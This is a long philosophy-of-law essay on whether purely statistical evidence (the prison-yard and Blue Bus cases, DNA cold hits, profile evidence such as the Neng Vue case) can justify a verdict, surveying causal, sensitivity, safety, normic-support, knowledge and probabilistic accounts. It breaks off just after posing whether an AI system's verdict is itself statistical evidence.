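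Thomson explains why this matters by appealing to luck. In her example, Tice fires 95 pellets at Summers, and Simonson, acting independently, fires five. A single pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose it was. A jury that convicts Tice of murder because 95 of the 100 pellets were his has a very good reason to think him guilty. But if the jury is right, Thomson argues, that is just luck, as it would be for someone who announced that a particular lottery ticket would lose. A causal connection provides what she calls a guarantee. She offers this as an interpretation of what supporters of individualized evidence feel, and says she has "considerable sympathy" with them.

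The main objection to the causal condition concerns mistaken witnesses. Blome-Tillmann points out in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* that a crime the defendant did not commit cannot have caused anyone to testify that he did. So if an honest witness misidentifies an innocent man, the condition fails, however credible she seemed. But courts sometimes convict innocent people even though they weighed the evidence correctly, and an account of proof should allow for that.

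Blome-Tillmann's version of the condition is narrower than Thomson's, since it leaves out the drunken party and the second crash, but the wider version has the same problem. Thomson's article contains a partial reply. The jury must be sure that it has a guarantee, to whatever degree the standard of proof demands, but it need not have one. Jurors who believe an honest but mistaken witness can be that sure. On this reading, the probability threshold still applies, but to the claim that the evidence exists because the defendant did it.

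The probability of that claim can differ from the probability of guilt. The passer-by from the first section is right about the colour of a bus 80% of the time. Suppose she sees clearly 60% of the time and guesses otherwise, and half of her guesses are right. With even prior odds, when she says "blue" the probability that the bus was blue is 0.8, but the probability that its colour caused her answer is only 0.6. That is still more than half, so Mrs Brown wins. When the evidence is the fleet share, the probability that the bus was blue is again 0.8, but the probability that its colour caused the evidence is zero.

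### Would the court have convicted him anyway?

Enoch and colleagues use a counterfactual condition called sensitivity. A court's finding is sensitive if the court would most probably not have made it had it been false. Suppose the defendant in the prison yard had stayed out of the attack. The camera would have shown 98 attackers instead of 99, and a court willing to convict on percentages would still have convicted him at 98%, so his conviction is insensitive. A conviction based on a reliable eyewitness's testimony is probably sensitive, because she would probably not have said she saw him kill the guard if he had been standing in the corner.

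Some statistical findings pass this test. Blome-Tillmann imagines Sarah, who is walking to the pub to watch a game when she sees people climbing into the stadium without paying and joins them on impulse. Security cameras photograph her inside, where 70% of the crowd did not pay. If she had not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and would not have been photographed or sued. The finding against her is therefore sensitive, although the proof is just a percentage.

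Misleading testimony fails the test, as it did Thomson's, because when a finding of guilt is false, what the court actually believes shows what it would believe in that case. The philosopher Martin Smith builds on this in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, where he makes the more basic complaint that a judge can't apply the test from inside the trial. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, the till records only one sale, and police stop Joe with one of the televisions. If Joe is an opportunistic thief, he would otherwise have left with nothing and the court wouldn't have found him guilty, so the finding is sensitive. If he is the customer who paid, it is insensitive. The judge would therefore need to know whether Joe is guilty to find out whether the evidence against him passes.

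Eyewitness testimony raises the same difficulty, because whether it is sensitive may depend on a secret grudge. If sensitivity were the standard of proof, two courts with identical evidence against two defendants might have to reach opposite verdicts because of facts that neither could discover. Smith finds this unacceptable and notes that Thomson's causal condition has a similar problem.

Enoch and colleagues reply that although bad testimony fails the test, the important difference is that even good statistical evidence fails it. Sarah and Joe pose a problem for this reply, since the statistical evidence against them seems as good as such evidence can get. The weaker claim that sensitivity marks the difference in most central cases is easier to defend.

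They also deny that the law should value sensitivity or knowledge for its own sake. Suppose you have to choose between two criminal justice systems for your children. One convicts only on evidence that passes the philosophers' tests, and the other convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be "epistemological fetishism".

Instead, they defend the distinction by its effect on incentives. If a prisoner expects the court to convict him on the percentage, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to stay out of the attack. Punishment can deter him only if it depends on what he does, which is roughly what sensitivity measures. Smith's complaint is weaker here, because a legislator choosing a general rule doesn't need to know whether a particular defendant is guilty. It is less clear how the argument applies to Joe. Convicting everyone found with a television would deter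 opportunistic looters, but it would also deter paying customers.

### How easily could the verdict have been wrong?

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard prefers a condition called safety. A verdict is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that no small change in events would have led the court to convict an innocent person on the same kind of evidence. A given lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but it would win if just a few balls fell differently. Similarly, the prosecutors in the prison yard case would have put the innocent man on trial if they had just drawn a different name. A witness who saw the killer's face up close in good light could not so easily have been wrong.

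One objection is that people at risk of a wrongful conviction have no reason to care about this kind of closeness rather than about probability. An innocent person who had to choose between a 1% risk of conviction by lottery and a 3% risk of conviction through a witness's bizarre mistake would surely choose the lottery. More generally, *Statistical Evidence* (2022) holds that epistemic reasons unrelated to accuracy do not straightforwardly show that statistics are not enough for legal responsibility. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, also doubt that safety is valuable in this context. Pritchard would reply that an outcome that could very easily happen is a serious risk even if it is improbable, but this won't persuade anyone who already measures risk by probability.

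A false verdict can't be safe either, since what actually happened is the closest possibility of all, and the verdict is wrong about it. Pritchard responds by judging closeness relative to the information before the court. This allows for honest mistakes and gives judges a test they can apply, but they still need a way to tell which errors are close given that information.

### Errors that call for an explanation

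Smith's own proposal is normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. Suppose the eyewitness says that she saw this prisoner kill the guard, and he turns out to be innocent. Something must explain why her testimony was false. Perhaps she lied, or the killer looked like him. If the court convicts on the percentage and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, no such explanation is needed, because everyone knew that one of the 100 men was innocent and he happened to be that man.

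A judge can apply this test without first deciding whether the defendant is guilty. Mistaken testimony can also pass it, so the account allows for blameless wrongful convictions. Smith applies the test to all the evidence together, so a case can lose its support as more evidence comes in. If the witness to a bus accident admits under cross-examination that she is prone to colour hallucinations, her naming the wrong colour would no longer need a special explanation.

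Evidence that includes a percentage can still pass the test. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp* (1980), a Michigan appeals court considered damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo. Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Commentators often cite the case as a verdict based on statistics alone, but Smith thinks the logo provided normic support, because a Hertz logo on somebody else's truck would need explaining. Adding the 90% figure doesn't remove that support.

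He proposes normic support as a necessary condition, probably combined with a probability threshold. An eyewitness's mistake may always need an explanation yet still be fairly likely, because so many things can distort what people see and remember. Normic support alone could then allow a conviction on weak evidence.

Enoch and colleagues agree that Smith has noticed something important, but find the idea of "calling for an explanation" too obscure to explain much. For example, when 99 men in the prison yard join an attack and one does not, there is surely some explanation of why he stayed out. Smith has to say that this is the wrong thing to explain, because the video already establishes that one man stayed out. He has to ask instead whether it would take any further explanation for that man to be the defendant rather than someone else.

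### Ruling out alternatives, and knowing

For Georgi Gardiner, proof means ruling out the relevant alternatives to guilt. A court can ignore far-fetched possibilities, but it can't convict while a serious one remains. The percentage in the prison yard doesn't rule out the possibility that the defendant was the man in the corner, but testimony from someone who watched him attack the guard does. That testimony may not rule out an identical twin, but the court can ignore that possibility until something in the case suggests he has one.

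It is difficult to decide which alternatives are relevant. If relevance depended on probability, a 1% possibility might be small enough to ignore, and the court could convict the prisoner. A supporter of the account could reply that the prosecution's evidence makes the alternative relevant, since the video shows a man standing apart. This reply is plausible for the prison yard but doesn't yet provide a general test. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* derives three requirements from the nature and role of standards of proof and argues that safety, normic support and relevant alternatives each fail at least one. It concludes that the debate should pay more attention to values.

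Other philosophers take the lottery comparison at face value and hold that a court needs knowledge. In the simplest version, defended by Clayton Littlejohn, a court should convict only if it knows that the defendant is guilty. We don't know just from the odds that a lottery ticket has lost, and for the same reason the court doesn't know that the prisoner took part. Believing a trustworthy eyewitness, however, can give the court knowledge. Blome-Tillmann rejects the causal and sensitivity accounts and also bases his proposal on knowledge.

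If a court must know that a defendant is guilty, every wrongful conviction breaches the standard, because nobody can know something false. The standard could instead require only that the court reasonably believes it knows, or that it probably knows. Sarah Moss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, thinks that a probabilistic belief can itself be knowledge. On her view, the civil standard requires the court to be at least 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and this confidence must amount to knowledge. The criminal standard requires either knowledge that guilt is extremely likely or knowledge of guilt itself. The first version of the criminal standard allows for honest mistakes, because the evidence can make an innocent person's guilt extremely likely.

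But it seems easy to know that a prisoner picked at random from the yard is 99% likely to be guilty. Moss must either deny that a court would know this or require knowledge of guilt itself in criminal trials. The second option would not help with Blue Bus, since a civil court needs only probabilistic knowledge. Lawyers may also find the approach foreign. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* mentions the evidence scholar Ronald Allen's observation that the word "knowledge" is suspiciously absent from large parts of legal doctrine. The "actual belief" that the Massachusetts court demanded in *Sargent* is a weaker requirement than knowledge.

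### Why a DNA match divides the accounts

The accounts that agree about the prison yard disagree about a pure cold hit. Smith thinks a cold hit lacks normic support. If the suspect is innocent, someone may have contaminated the sample or tried to frame him, but he and the culprit may also just happen to share a profile. That coincidence, however unlikely, needs no special explanation. A normic standard would therefore block convictions on a cold hit alone.

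The sensitivity account gives the opposite result in the ordinary case. If the suspect left the DNA while committing the crime, there would have been no match had he not committed it. As with Joe, the evidence is sensitive only if he is guilty.

Thomson's account also seems to favour DNA evidence. In one of her examples, a witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man kill someone, and the defendant, Mullins, has all four features. If one man in ten million has them and there are a billion men, about 100 men fit the description, and the probability that Mullins is the killer is only 1%. The testimony does not distinguish him from the other 99. Thomson then adds a fifth feature, a single eye in the middle of the forehead, which she supposes would occur once in 100 billion men. Mullins is now almost certainly the only man who fits, so the testimony becomes individualized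 evidence against him. A sufficiently rare DNA profile should work in the same way. But the belief that nobody else fits is based on a frequency, so on her account statistics can help turn a description of many people into evidence against one, even though they can't prove guilt alone.

On the safety, relevant alternatives and knowledge accounts, the result depends on how one regards a coincidental match. Such a match resembles a lottery win because it requires only chance. But if the profile is so rare that probably nobody else alive has it, a second person with that profile is hard to describe as a nearby possibility or a serious alternative.

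Di Bello (2019), in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if cold hits lack normic support, then virtually all other trial evidence lacks it too. This threatens Smith's account because a witness may pick out the wrong man who happens to look like the culprit, and a resemblance between strangers is as much a coincidence as a shared DNA profile. If Smith says that the resemblance would need explaining, he has to say why the shared profile would not. Smith leaves open whether the conflict between his standard and cold-hit convictions is a reason to criticise the convictions or to reject the standard. Many appeals courts have accepted such convictions, so his account fits this part of legal practice poorly.

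### Comparing two hypotheses

Other accounts still rely on probability but differ on which probability matters. The legal scholar Edward Cheng and others have proposed the likelihood ratio account, which requires evidence to be more probable if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses whether or not one of them hit Mrs Brown, so its fleet share has a likelihood ratio of 1 and proves nothing, while the passer-by's testimony has a ratio of 4.

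The prison yard is less straightforward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Dahlman argues that the ratio for purely statistical evidence is well above 1 on plausible assumptions, while Di Bello argues that in cases like the prison yard it is strictly unknown, because it depends on what background information one takes into account. Suppose the prison holds 1,000 men, of whom 100 were in the yard. Starting from the whole prison, 99 men are guilty and 901 are innocent. A guilty man was certainly in the yard, while an innocent man had a chance of 1 in 901 of being the one who was there. The likelihood ratio for being in the yard is therefore 901, and

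posterior odds = 901 × 99/901 = 99 to 1

If we start from the men in the yard instead, the prior odds are already 99 to 1. Being in the yard no longer distinguishes the guilty from the innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds are again 99 to 1. The same fact can be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on where the calculation starts. Supporters of the account therefore need a rule for choosing the starting point.

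A high likelihood ratio is not enough either. Without the fifth feature, the description of Mullins has a ratio of about ten million, but there is still a 99% chance that he is innocent. A court using a likelihood ratio standard would convict him unless it also considered prior odds.

Roush, in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, gives a better reason to care about likelihoods. In an example she takes from the philosopher Jonathan Adler, one in every 1,000 items a factory makes is defective. One inspector approves everything without looking and is right 99.9% of the time. A second uses a detector that is right 99.7% of the time. In a million items, the first makes 1,000 mistakes, all of them defective items let through. The second makes about 3,000 mistakes, but lets through only about three defective items and rejects 2,997 good ones. Which inspector is better depends on the product.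 Roush supposes that the items are masks that protect health workers from infection, in which case the second may be better despite making more mistakes.

A court that convicts on a percentage alone cannot tell the innocent from the guilty. In Roush's version of the prison yard, 24 of 25 prisoners attack the guard. A court that relies on this figure will be right about 96% of them, but it is certain to convict the innocent man if it tries him. This partly answers Enoch and colleagues' argument about the two justice systems, because accuracy can mean either the share of verdicts that are right or the protection a trial gives an innocent defendant. But an innocent prisoner might care more about his overall risk, and if prosecutors pick one of the 25 at random, he has only a 4% chance of facing trial.

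Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that fact-finders don't work with probabilities in this way. On their theory, relative plausibility, a court compares the explanations the two sides offer. A side wins if its explanation is more plausible than the other's by as much as the standard of proof requires. Plausibility depends on factors such as coherence, simplicity and how much of the evidence the explanation covers. In the prison yard case, the prosecution says the defendant was one of the attackers, and the defence says he was the man in the corner. The two stories fit the video equally well, and neither is simpler. In the eyewitness case, the defence has to explain why the witness named the wrong man, which usually makes its story less plausible. A DNA match similarly favours the simple story that the defendant left the sample.

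Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that this theory and probability theory are not rivals. He compares the dispute to describing a computer program. One can say that a program sorts numbers, or one can specify the procedure by which it sorts them, and faults in one procedure don't show that the first description competes with it. In the same way, relative plausibility describes the court's task, which is to compare explanations, and probability offers a way to carry it out. Lazic relies on a result by the physicist Richard Cox. If degrees of plausibility are numbers that meet some basic requirements of consistency, such as not depending on the order in which one considers the evidence, then they obey the rules of probability. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then their posterior odds:

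relative plausibility = likelihood ratio × prior odds

One way to account for simplicity is to give more complicated explanations lower starting odds. For example, an explanation with six unconnected killers would start with lower odds than one with a lone killer, even if the evidence fits both equally well.

This makes the two theories compatible, but the puzzle returns. The posterior odds in the prison yard are 99 to 1, so if relative plausibility is just posterior odds, the prosecution's explanation is 99 times as plausible and the court should convict. To avoid that conclusion, Allen and Pardo would have to exclude the 99% figure from the comparison or deny that plausibility is a number that follows Cox's requirements. Lazic's argument supports using probability to compare explanations consistently, but it does not show that the more probable explanation always amounts to proof.

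### Trusting a single model

A simpler possibility is that the true probability of guilt is lower than it looks. A figure such as 99% comes from a statistical model, and the model may be wrong. Perhaps the camera missed someone, or the prosecutors' choice was not really random. Suppose there is a 10% chance of some such flaw, and that if there is one the probability of guilt is only 50%. The overall probability is then

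0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941

which falls short of a 95% threshold. When statistics are the only evidence, everything depends on one model, whereas with several independent pieces of evidence a flaw in one of them need not be fatal. The same applies to DNA. If one person in a billion shares a profile but a laboratory mixes up one sample in 10,000, the risk of a false match is close to one in 10,000.

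An eyewitness can be wrong too, but a court knows to ask about her eyesight, the light and her motives. With statistics, an impressive figure for one kind of error can distract people from the others. The legal scholar David Kaye thinks a court should lower its estimate when a party offers only statistics, because the lack of other evidence is suspicious. Similarly, the legal scholar Dale Nance thinks the defendant should win when expected evidence is missing.

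These explanations suit real lawsuits such as *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, where nobody had counted the other buses and the claimant might have found out more. They are less convincing for the prison yard, where, by stipulation, the 99% is correct and no other evidence exists. The usual reply is that readers may not fully accept those stipulations, since nobody has such a guarantee about a real statistic. Experiments could test whether people would still object if they did accept them.

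The table applies each account to the prison yard, to a credible eyewitness and to a pure cold hit.

| Account | Prison yard | Eyewitness | DNA cold hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | Fails | Passes if the court is sure enough that the crime caused her testimony | Passes if probably nobody else has the profile |
| Sensitivity | Fails | Passes if she is right and reliable | Passes if he left the DNA while committing the crime |
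| Safety | Fails | Passes if she could not easily have been wrong | Disputable |
| Normic support | Fails | Passes, even if she is wrong | Fails, according to Smith |
| Relevant alternatives | Fails | Passes if no serious alternative remains | Depends on whether coincidence is a serious alternative |
| Knowledge | Fails, though less clearly on Moss's version | Passes if her testimony gives the court knowledge | Disputable |
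| Likelihood ratio | Fails if the ratio is 1, which is disputed | Passes if the ratio is high | Passes |
| Relative plausibility | Tie, unless the 99% itself counts | Passes if a mistake is the worse explanation | Usually passes |
| Doubt about the model | Fails only if the 99% is open to doubt | Passes if she stands up to questioning | Depends on the risk of laboratory error |

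## Does belonging to a group count toward guilt, and is it fair to use it?

The prisoners in the yard are an unusual group because each man belongs to it by accident and for only one afternoon. Membership lasts longer in the groups that come up in ordinary criminal cases, such as people with a burglary record, young men or members of an ethnic minority. Prosecutors would normally use profile evidence, which shows that a defendant belongs to such a group, to strengthen a case that also rests on other evidence. Scholars disagree about whether profile evidence makes guilt more probable at all and, if it does, whether a court may use it.

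In 1992 a package of raw opium arrived at the Minneapolis flat of two Hmong brothers, Neng and Lee Vue, whose family had emigrated from Laos. Police watched the delivery and arrested them. At trial an expert testified that 95% of opium smuggling cases in the area involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. The jury convicted the brothers, but a federal appeals court reversed the convictions in *United States of America v. Neng Vue* (Arnold, 1994). According to *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (Di Bello and O'Neil, 2020), the court objected that the prosecution had invited jurors to "put the Vues' racial and cultural background into the balance".

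### Some burglary, or this burglary

Many scholars who oppose profile evidence accept that it raises the probability of guilt, and object to it on other grounds. Di Bello and colleagues deny that it does. They begin with the calculation they want to reject. Suppose that people with earlier convictions commit 80% of the burglaries in an area, and that 1% of the population has such a record. Burglars are rare, so the 1% also serves as the rate among people who are not burglars:

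likelihood ratio = 80% ÷ 1% = 80

If other evidence, such as a matching shoe size, had made a suspect 50% likely to be guilty, his record would raise that to 80/81, or about 99%. For the Vues, the likelihood ratio is 95% ÷ 6%, or about 15, which would raise a 50% probability to just under 94%. Di Bello and O'Neil also say that a Hmong person in the area was 297 times more likely to be trafficking than anyone else, but that figure is the ratio of the two groups' offending rates, not the likelihood ratio for the evidence that a suspect is Hmong.

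The argument against this calculation has three premises. First, a criminal charge concerns a specific crime at a specific time and place. Second, evidence counts towards guilt only if it makes that charge more probable. Third, a profile makes it little or no more probable. A burglary record may well support the generic hypothesis that a man commits a burglary at some point in his life, but the court has to decide whether he committed the burglary he is charged with.

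The argument depends on the third premise. The specific likelihood ratio requires the probability that the person who committed this particular burglary has a record. One could set it at 1%, the rate in the population, arguing that a single crime does not change anybody's lasting traits. The ratio would then be 1 and the record would be irrelevant. One could instead use the 80% figure for burglaries in general. Di Bello and colleagues reject both options because burglaries differ. In their example there are four equally common kinds, and the share of culprits with a record is 40% in wealthy areas by day, 70% in wealthy areas at night, 90% in poor areas by day and 95% in poor areas at night. The average is about 74%, which gives a ratio of about 74. For a daytime burglary in a wealthy area, the ratio is 40. If nobody knows which kind of burglary it was, they say, the share could be anything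 from 40% to 95%, and the specific ratio is effectively undefined.

This example doesn't support the paper's conclusion. Every share in it gives a ratio of at least 40, so if a suspect was 50% likely to be guilty, learning of his record would raise that to between 97.6% and 99%. The record would be worthless only for a kind of burglary in which people with records were no more common among the culprits than in the population. There may be such burglaries, but a court would need some reason to think it was dealing with one. The paper also first declines to assume that the share equals the population rate, which leaves the ratio unknown. It later describes the ratio as close to 1, which is a different claim.

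A second example has a similar problem. Di Bello and colleagues imagine a suspect who is 50% likely to have committed a particular burglary, and then infallible proof that he commits a burglary at some point in his life. They say it is unclear how the proof makes him more likely to be guilty of this one. But the proof is true of every guilty suspect, so it can only rule out innocent ones. If 100 of 200 such suspects are guilty, and one of the 100 innocent ones commits a different burglary, the proof fits 101 suspects, of whom 100 are guilty.

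A better reason to doubt the figure of 80 is that the 1% is the rate in the general population, and police do not arrest people at random. If detectives look first among known burglars, perhaps 60% of the innocent people they arrest have a record. Even if every guilty person they arrested also had one, the ratio would be only 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7. The Minneapolis figure has a related weakness, because it counts only the smuggling cases that came to light, and officers who searched Hmong families' parcels more often would have found more of them. A profile may therefore add little to a case, depending on how the police found the suspect.

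Di Bello and colleagues accept that all evidence rests on generalizations, so they distinguish ordinary evidence from profiles by its presumed causal link to the crime. A sighting of a young man at the scene has such a link, but statistics showing that young men commit more crimes of this type do not. Motive also passes their test. A quarrel with the victim helps predict a killing, much as a profile does, but it concerns this particular victim.

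That seems to describe correctly how the two kinds of evidence differ, but it doesn't show that only one of them has weight. The share of killers who had quarrelled with their victims must also vary from one kind of killing to another, so a court will seldom know the specific ratio for a motive either. Not knowing the ratio would therefore be as much a reason to disqualify the quarrel as the burglary record.

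The argument also does not apply to the prison yard case, which Di Bello and colleagues do not count as profile evidence. The 99% in that case is already a figure about this attack, so whatever is wrong with convicting the prisoner cannot be a gap between the generic claim and the specific one.

### Which group?

In 2001 Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson asked in an article whether it is a crime to belong to a reference class. Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* reports that they stressed how hard it is to establish the right class, and praised the appeals court in *Shonubi* for demanding specific evidence. In Bolinger's example, a prisoner called Alex was in a yard where 95 of 100 men joined an attack, but he is also a pacifist, and only 5% of pacifists ever take part in assaults.

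Dividing a group more finely can reverse a pattern. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, though, women tended to be admitted at a higher rate than men. Their overall rate was lower because women were more likely to apply to the departments that rejected most applicants. The university-wide figures would have misled anyone who used them to judge one woman's chances.

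The same difficulty affects the scores that software gives people. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, about 70% of the people in each group who score 70% turn out to have the predicted property. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this does not guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups at once. This contradicts how many writers on algorithmic fairness interpret calibration.

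This objection applies to other kinds of evidence as well as statistics. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that some version of the problem affects every main interpretation of probability that is informative enough to guide reasoning. It certainly affects witnesses, since the passer-by who names bus colours correctly 80% of the time might do worse at night or when she is tired. Bolinger also reports a reply by the evidence scholar Peter Tillers, who thought that a ban on non-specific evidence would rule out inferences from a person's own past behaviour, and that justice or policy better explains the exclusion. The blog post *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?* (2004) points out that the statistics in *Shonubi* bore on the sentence, not on guilt.

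It is still reasonable to require anyone who offers a statistic about a group to explain why they chose that group, and to give the other side a chance to propose a different one.

### Is it fair to the defendant?

If group membership is some evidence of guilt, a court that ignores it needs a moral or practical reason. One possible reason, which David Wasserman and Amit Pundik have defended in different ways, is respect for the defendant's autonomy. Pundik had earlier examined the epistemic objections and, according to *Statistical Evidence*, concluded that none of them shows a defect that only statistical evidence has.

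Di Bello and O'Neil find the autonomy account unconvincing. A court can infer from a profile that a man committed a crime and still believe he chose it freely. They take more seriously the complaint that a profile treats him merely as a member of a group. But in their view, treating someone as an individual only requires being open to signs that he is an exception. An employer fails to do this if he rejects an applicant over an old conviction and ignores the applicant's long record of trustworthiness since. A trial lets the defendant present whatever sets him apart. This is a good answer when he has something to present, but the prisoner in the yard does not. Di Bello and O'Neil also acknowledge that a defendant like Neng Vue might be reluctant to distance himself from a group he identifies with.

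The argument from incentives that Enoch and colleagues used to explain the prison yard also applies to profiles, since a profile can be used against people who fit it whether or not they offend. Di Bello and colleagues attribute a similar concern about deterrence to Christian Dahlman. Di Bello and O'Neil reply that the effect is small unless the profile is almost enough to convict by itself. The brothers in Minneapolis still had strong reason to avoid opium, since there would have been no case without the package. Using a burglary record as evidence may not weaken deterrence at all, because the prospect of acquiring one could discourage a first burglary. Di Bello and O'Neil add that the state owes deterrence to the public, so weaker deterrence would not explain why the *defendant* has a complaint. Someone who defends the rule only for its effects could accept that.

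Di Bello and O'Neil's own objection to profile evidence is that it exposes some innocent people to a higher risk of conviction than others. Suppose that people without a college degree reoffend more often, so that wrongly acquitting a guilty one does more harm. A legislature responds by giving them six jurors and college graduates twelve. Even if the added risk of a false conviction is small enough to be worth the savings, an innocent defendant without a degree can object that the state protects other innocent people better on the same charge. Di Bello and O'Neil call this a right to equal protection, meaning a moral right rather than the clause in the American constitution. Profile evidence violates this right because it raises the risk of conviction only for innocent people who fit a profile, and lawmakers can tell in advance who they are. Other evidence can also incriminate innocent people,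 but nobody can tell in advance whom a witness will misidentify or who will have quarrelled with a future murder victim.

Some groups are misidentified more often than others. Di Bello and O'Neil cite an analysis of many experiments in which a white witness was 56% more likely than a Black witness to misidentify an innocent Black suspect. They answer that a rational court gives less weight to less reliable testimony, which offsets the difference. But it may not offset all of it. Suppose witnesses wrongly pick out 2% of innocent suspects in one group and 4% in another, and their testimony is still strong enough to convict in both groups after the court adjusts its weight. Innocent suspects in the second group then face twice the risk of wrongful conviction.

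To apply the discount, courts must also hear statistics about witnesses and the groups they tend to misidentify, so fairness sometimes requires more group data. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about software. It argues that people should not face uneven risks of misclassification because of a protected characteristic such as race, but that a system may have to use that characteristic explicitly to even out the risks.

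Di Bello's two accounts of profile evidence are hard to combine. In the 2020 paper, profile evidence is unfair because rational jurors give it the weight it deserves. If it deserves no weight, as the 2026 paper argues, rational jurors would ignore it and nobody's risk of mistaken conviction would rise. The fairness account also doesn't cover the prison yard case, as Di Bello and O'Neil accept, since anyone might find themselves at an event where most people are breaking the law.

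Bolinger's account covers both kinds of case by looking at the stakes. The evidence needed to settle a question with a verdict depends on how bad a mistake would be. A mistaken witness harms whoever happens to resemble the culprit, probably a different person each time, but when courts rely on ethnicity or gender, the same people bear the risk every time. Some of them will avoid the police, government offices and public places to protect themselves. The wrong is greater when people can't avoid having the trait, or have a right to it, as with religion, and smaller when they can avoid it, as with gang membership. Evidence from a person's own conduct lowers the stakes. For example, if Alex is innocent but freely signs a confession, he has little reason to complain that the court believed him.

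The threshold formula from the first section shows how this could produce the usual verdicts. Suppose that a false conviction on testimony is five times as bad as a false acquittal. The threshold is then 5/6, or about 83%, so a witness who makes guilt 85% probable is enough to convict. If a false conviction on a group figure is 30 times as bad, the threshold is 30/31, or about 97%, and the 95% from Alex's yard is not enough. With these invented ratios, however, the original prison yard, at 99%, would end in a conviction. Bolinger could say that a false conviction on a group figure is even worse than this, but presence in a yard is not a lasting trait and courts will rarely rely on it twice. She also requires the court's confidence to be resilient, meaning that further evidence is unlikely to change it much. Group figures often fail that test, as Alex's pacifism shows. It is less clear that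 they fail when the example stipulates that there is no further evidence to find.

*Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* (Adams, 2023) starts from the relationship between the defendant and the state. If a landlord lets the smoke detectors fail, his tenants are insecure even if there is never a fire. Security in this sense means those who could wrongly harm you take care not to, so your safety doesn't depend on luck. A trial puts people's basic interests at risk, so the state owes them this care. Adams thinks a court that convicts on a percentage has done nothing to guard against the possibility of innocence that the percentage leaves open. He also uses the idea to explain why Massachusetts, after learning that a laboratory chemist had been taking drugs at work, dropped more than 24,000 cases without first establishing how many of her results were wrong.

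Adams concedes that the public also has a right to security, including against offenders whom courts acquit, and that his framework alone does not settle which right should prevail. He suggests that DNA evidence is acceptable because society has come to regard its risks as normal. This makes his account flexible, but a society that got used to convictions based on fleet shares or crime statistics might have no grounds left to object to them. The account explains what a society protects by refusing such convictions better than it explains why the society should keep refusing them.

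### What refusing costs

Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, defends in more detail Krauss's point that refusing good statistics harms victims. Ross thinks courts should sometimes decide cases on statistics alone, but not in every kind of case. Even if women committed 99.9% of thefts of games consoles, he would not convict a woman on that figure when the only other suspect was a man, because repeated use of such statistics would oppress a group.

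Ross's main argument is against theories that apply the standards for an individual's beliefs to a court. Suppose you find a confidential file with DNA evidence that puts the probability that your new neighbour is a serial killer at 999,999 in a million. Perhaps you don't *know* that he is one, but you still won't give him your spare key, and you never have to decide the question. An individual can hedge in this way, but a court must either convict or acquit. So even if an individual should withhold belief, it doesn't follow that a court should acquit. One answer is that the burden of proof already requires the court to acquit if the prosecution hasn't proved its case. An acquittal means only that it hasn't, which is itself a way of withholding judgment. Ross is right, though, that this default harms someone.

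A court that tried all 100 prisoners would get 99 verdicts wrong if it acquitted them all and one wrong if it convicted them all. Even if a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, convicting everyone does less harm by this measure (9 versus 99). In 100 accidents like Mrs Brown's, a court that always found for Blue Bus would be wrong 80 times, compared with 20 if it always found against the company.

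Ross would nevertheless acquit in the prison yard case. Such cases are rare, a 1% chance of innocence is not far from a reasonable doubt, and convictions that seem unjust to people damage confidence in the courts. Refusing to convict on statistics alone does little harm there. It does much more harm when a stranger commits a sexual assault in a secluded park, the victim cannot describe him, and the only evidence is a database match to a DNA profile found in one in a billion people. Such cases are not especially rare, often no other evidence is available, and conviction rates for sexual offences are already low.

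Ross's figures make that case look stronger than it is. He treats one in a billion as the chance that the defendant is innocent, but it is the chance that an unrelated person would match. If any of 30 million men could have been the attacker, the expected number of other men who match is 0.03. The match alone then makes it about 97% probable that the DNA is the defendant's, which is lower than the 99% in the prison yard. With a profile frequency of one in a trillion, the probability rises above 99.99%. The chance of a matching relative or a laboratory error must be assessed separately. Ross mentions *R v. Watters*, in which an English court found a match insufficient because it had not ruled out the accused's brother. His argument therefore works for very rare profiles once the prosecution has dealt with those possibilities.

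In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross draws on lawsuits over drugs and industrial negligence in which injured people can prove that one of a group of companies harmed them, but often no evidence exists to show which one. He argues that leaving them without a remedy can be a serious injustice. In civil cases he would sometimes hold Blue Bus liable based on its share of the buses, since otherwise the injured person gets nothing. He finds this easier still to accept where one company runs all the bus services and only one bus in 10,000 is privately owned. He makes an exception where the practice would predictably be unfair to one company, which seems to be true of the town in the textbook example. If every claimant there relied on fleet shares, Blue Bus would pay for all the accidents and Red Bus, which causes a fifth of them, would never pay. Liability in proportion to market share, as in the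 *Sindell* litigation, avoids this and still compensates the injured.

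## Is an AI system's own verdict just statistical evidence?

An AI system's own answer is harder to classify than a fleet share or a burglary record, which a judge can see is a fact about a group. The model was trained on many other cases or texts, so its answer that Blue Bus is liable may reflect only what was true of similar companies in similar files. If so, a judge who relies on that answer relies on purely statistical evidence, even when the file contains no statistics.

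### Two bail hearings

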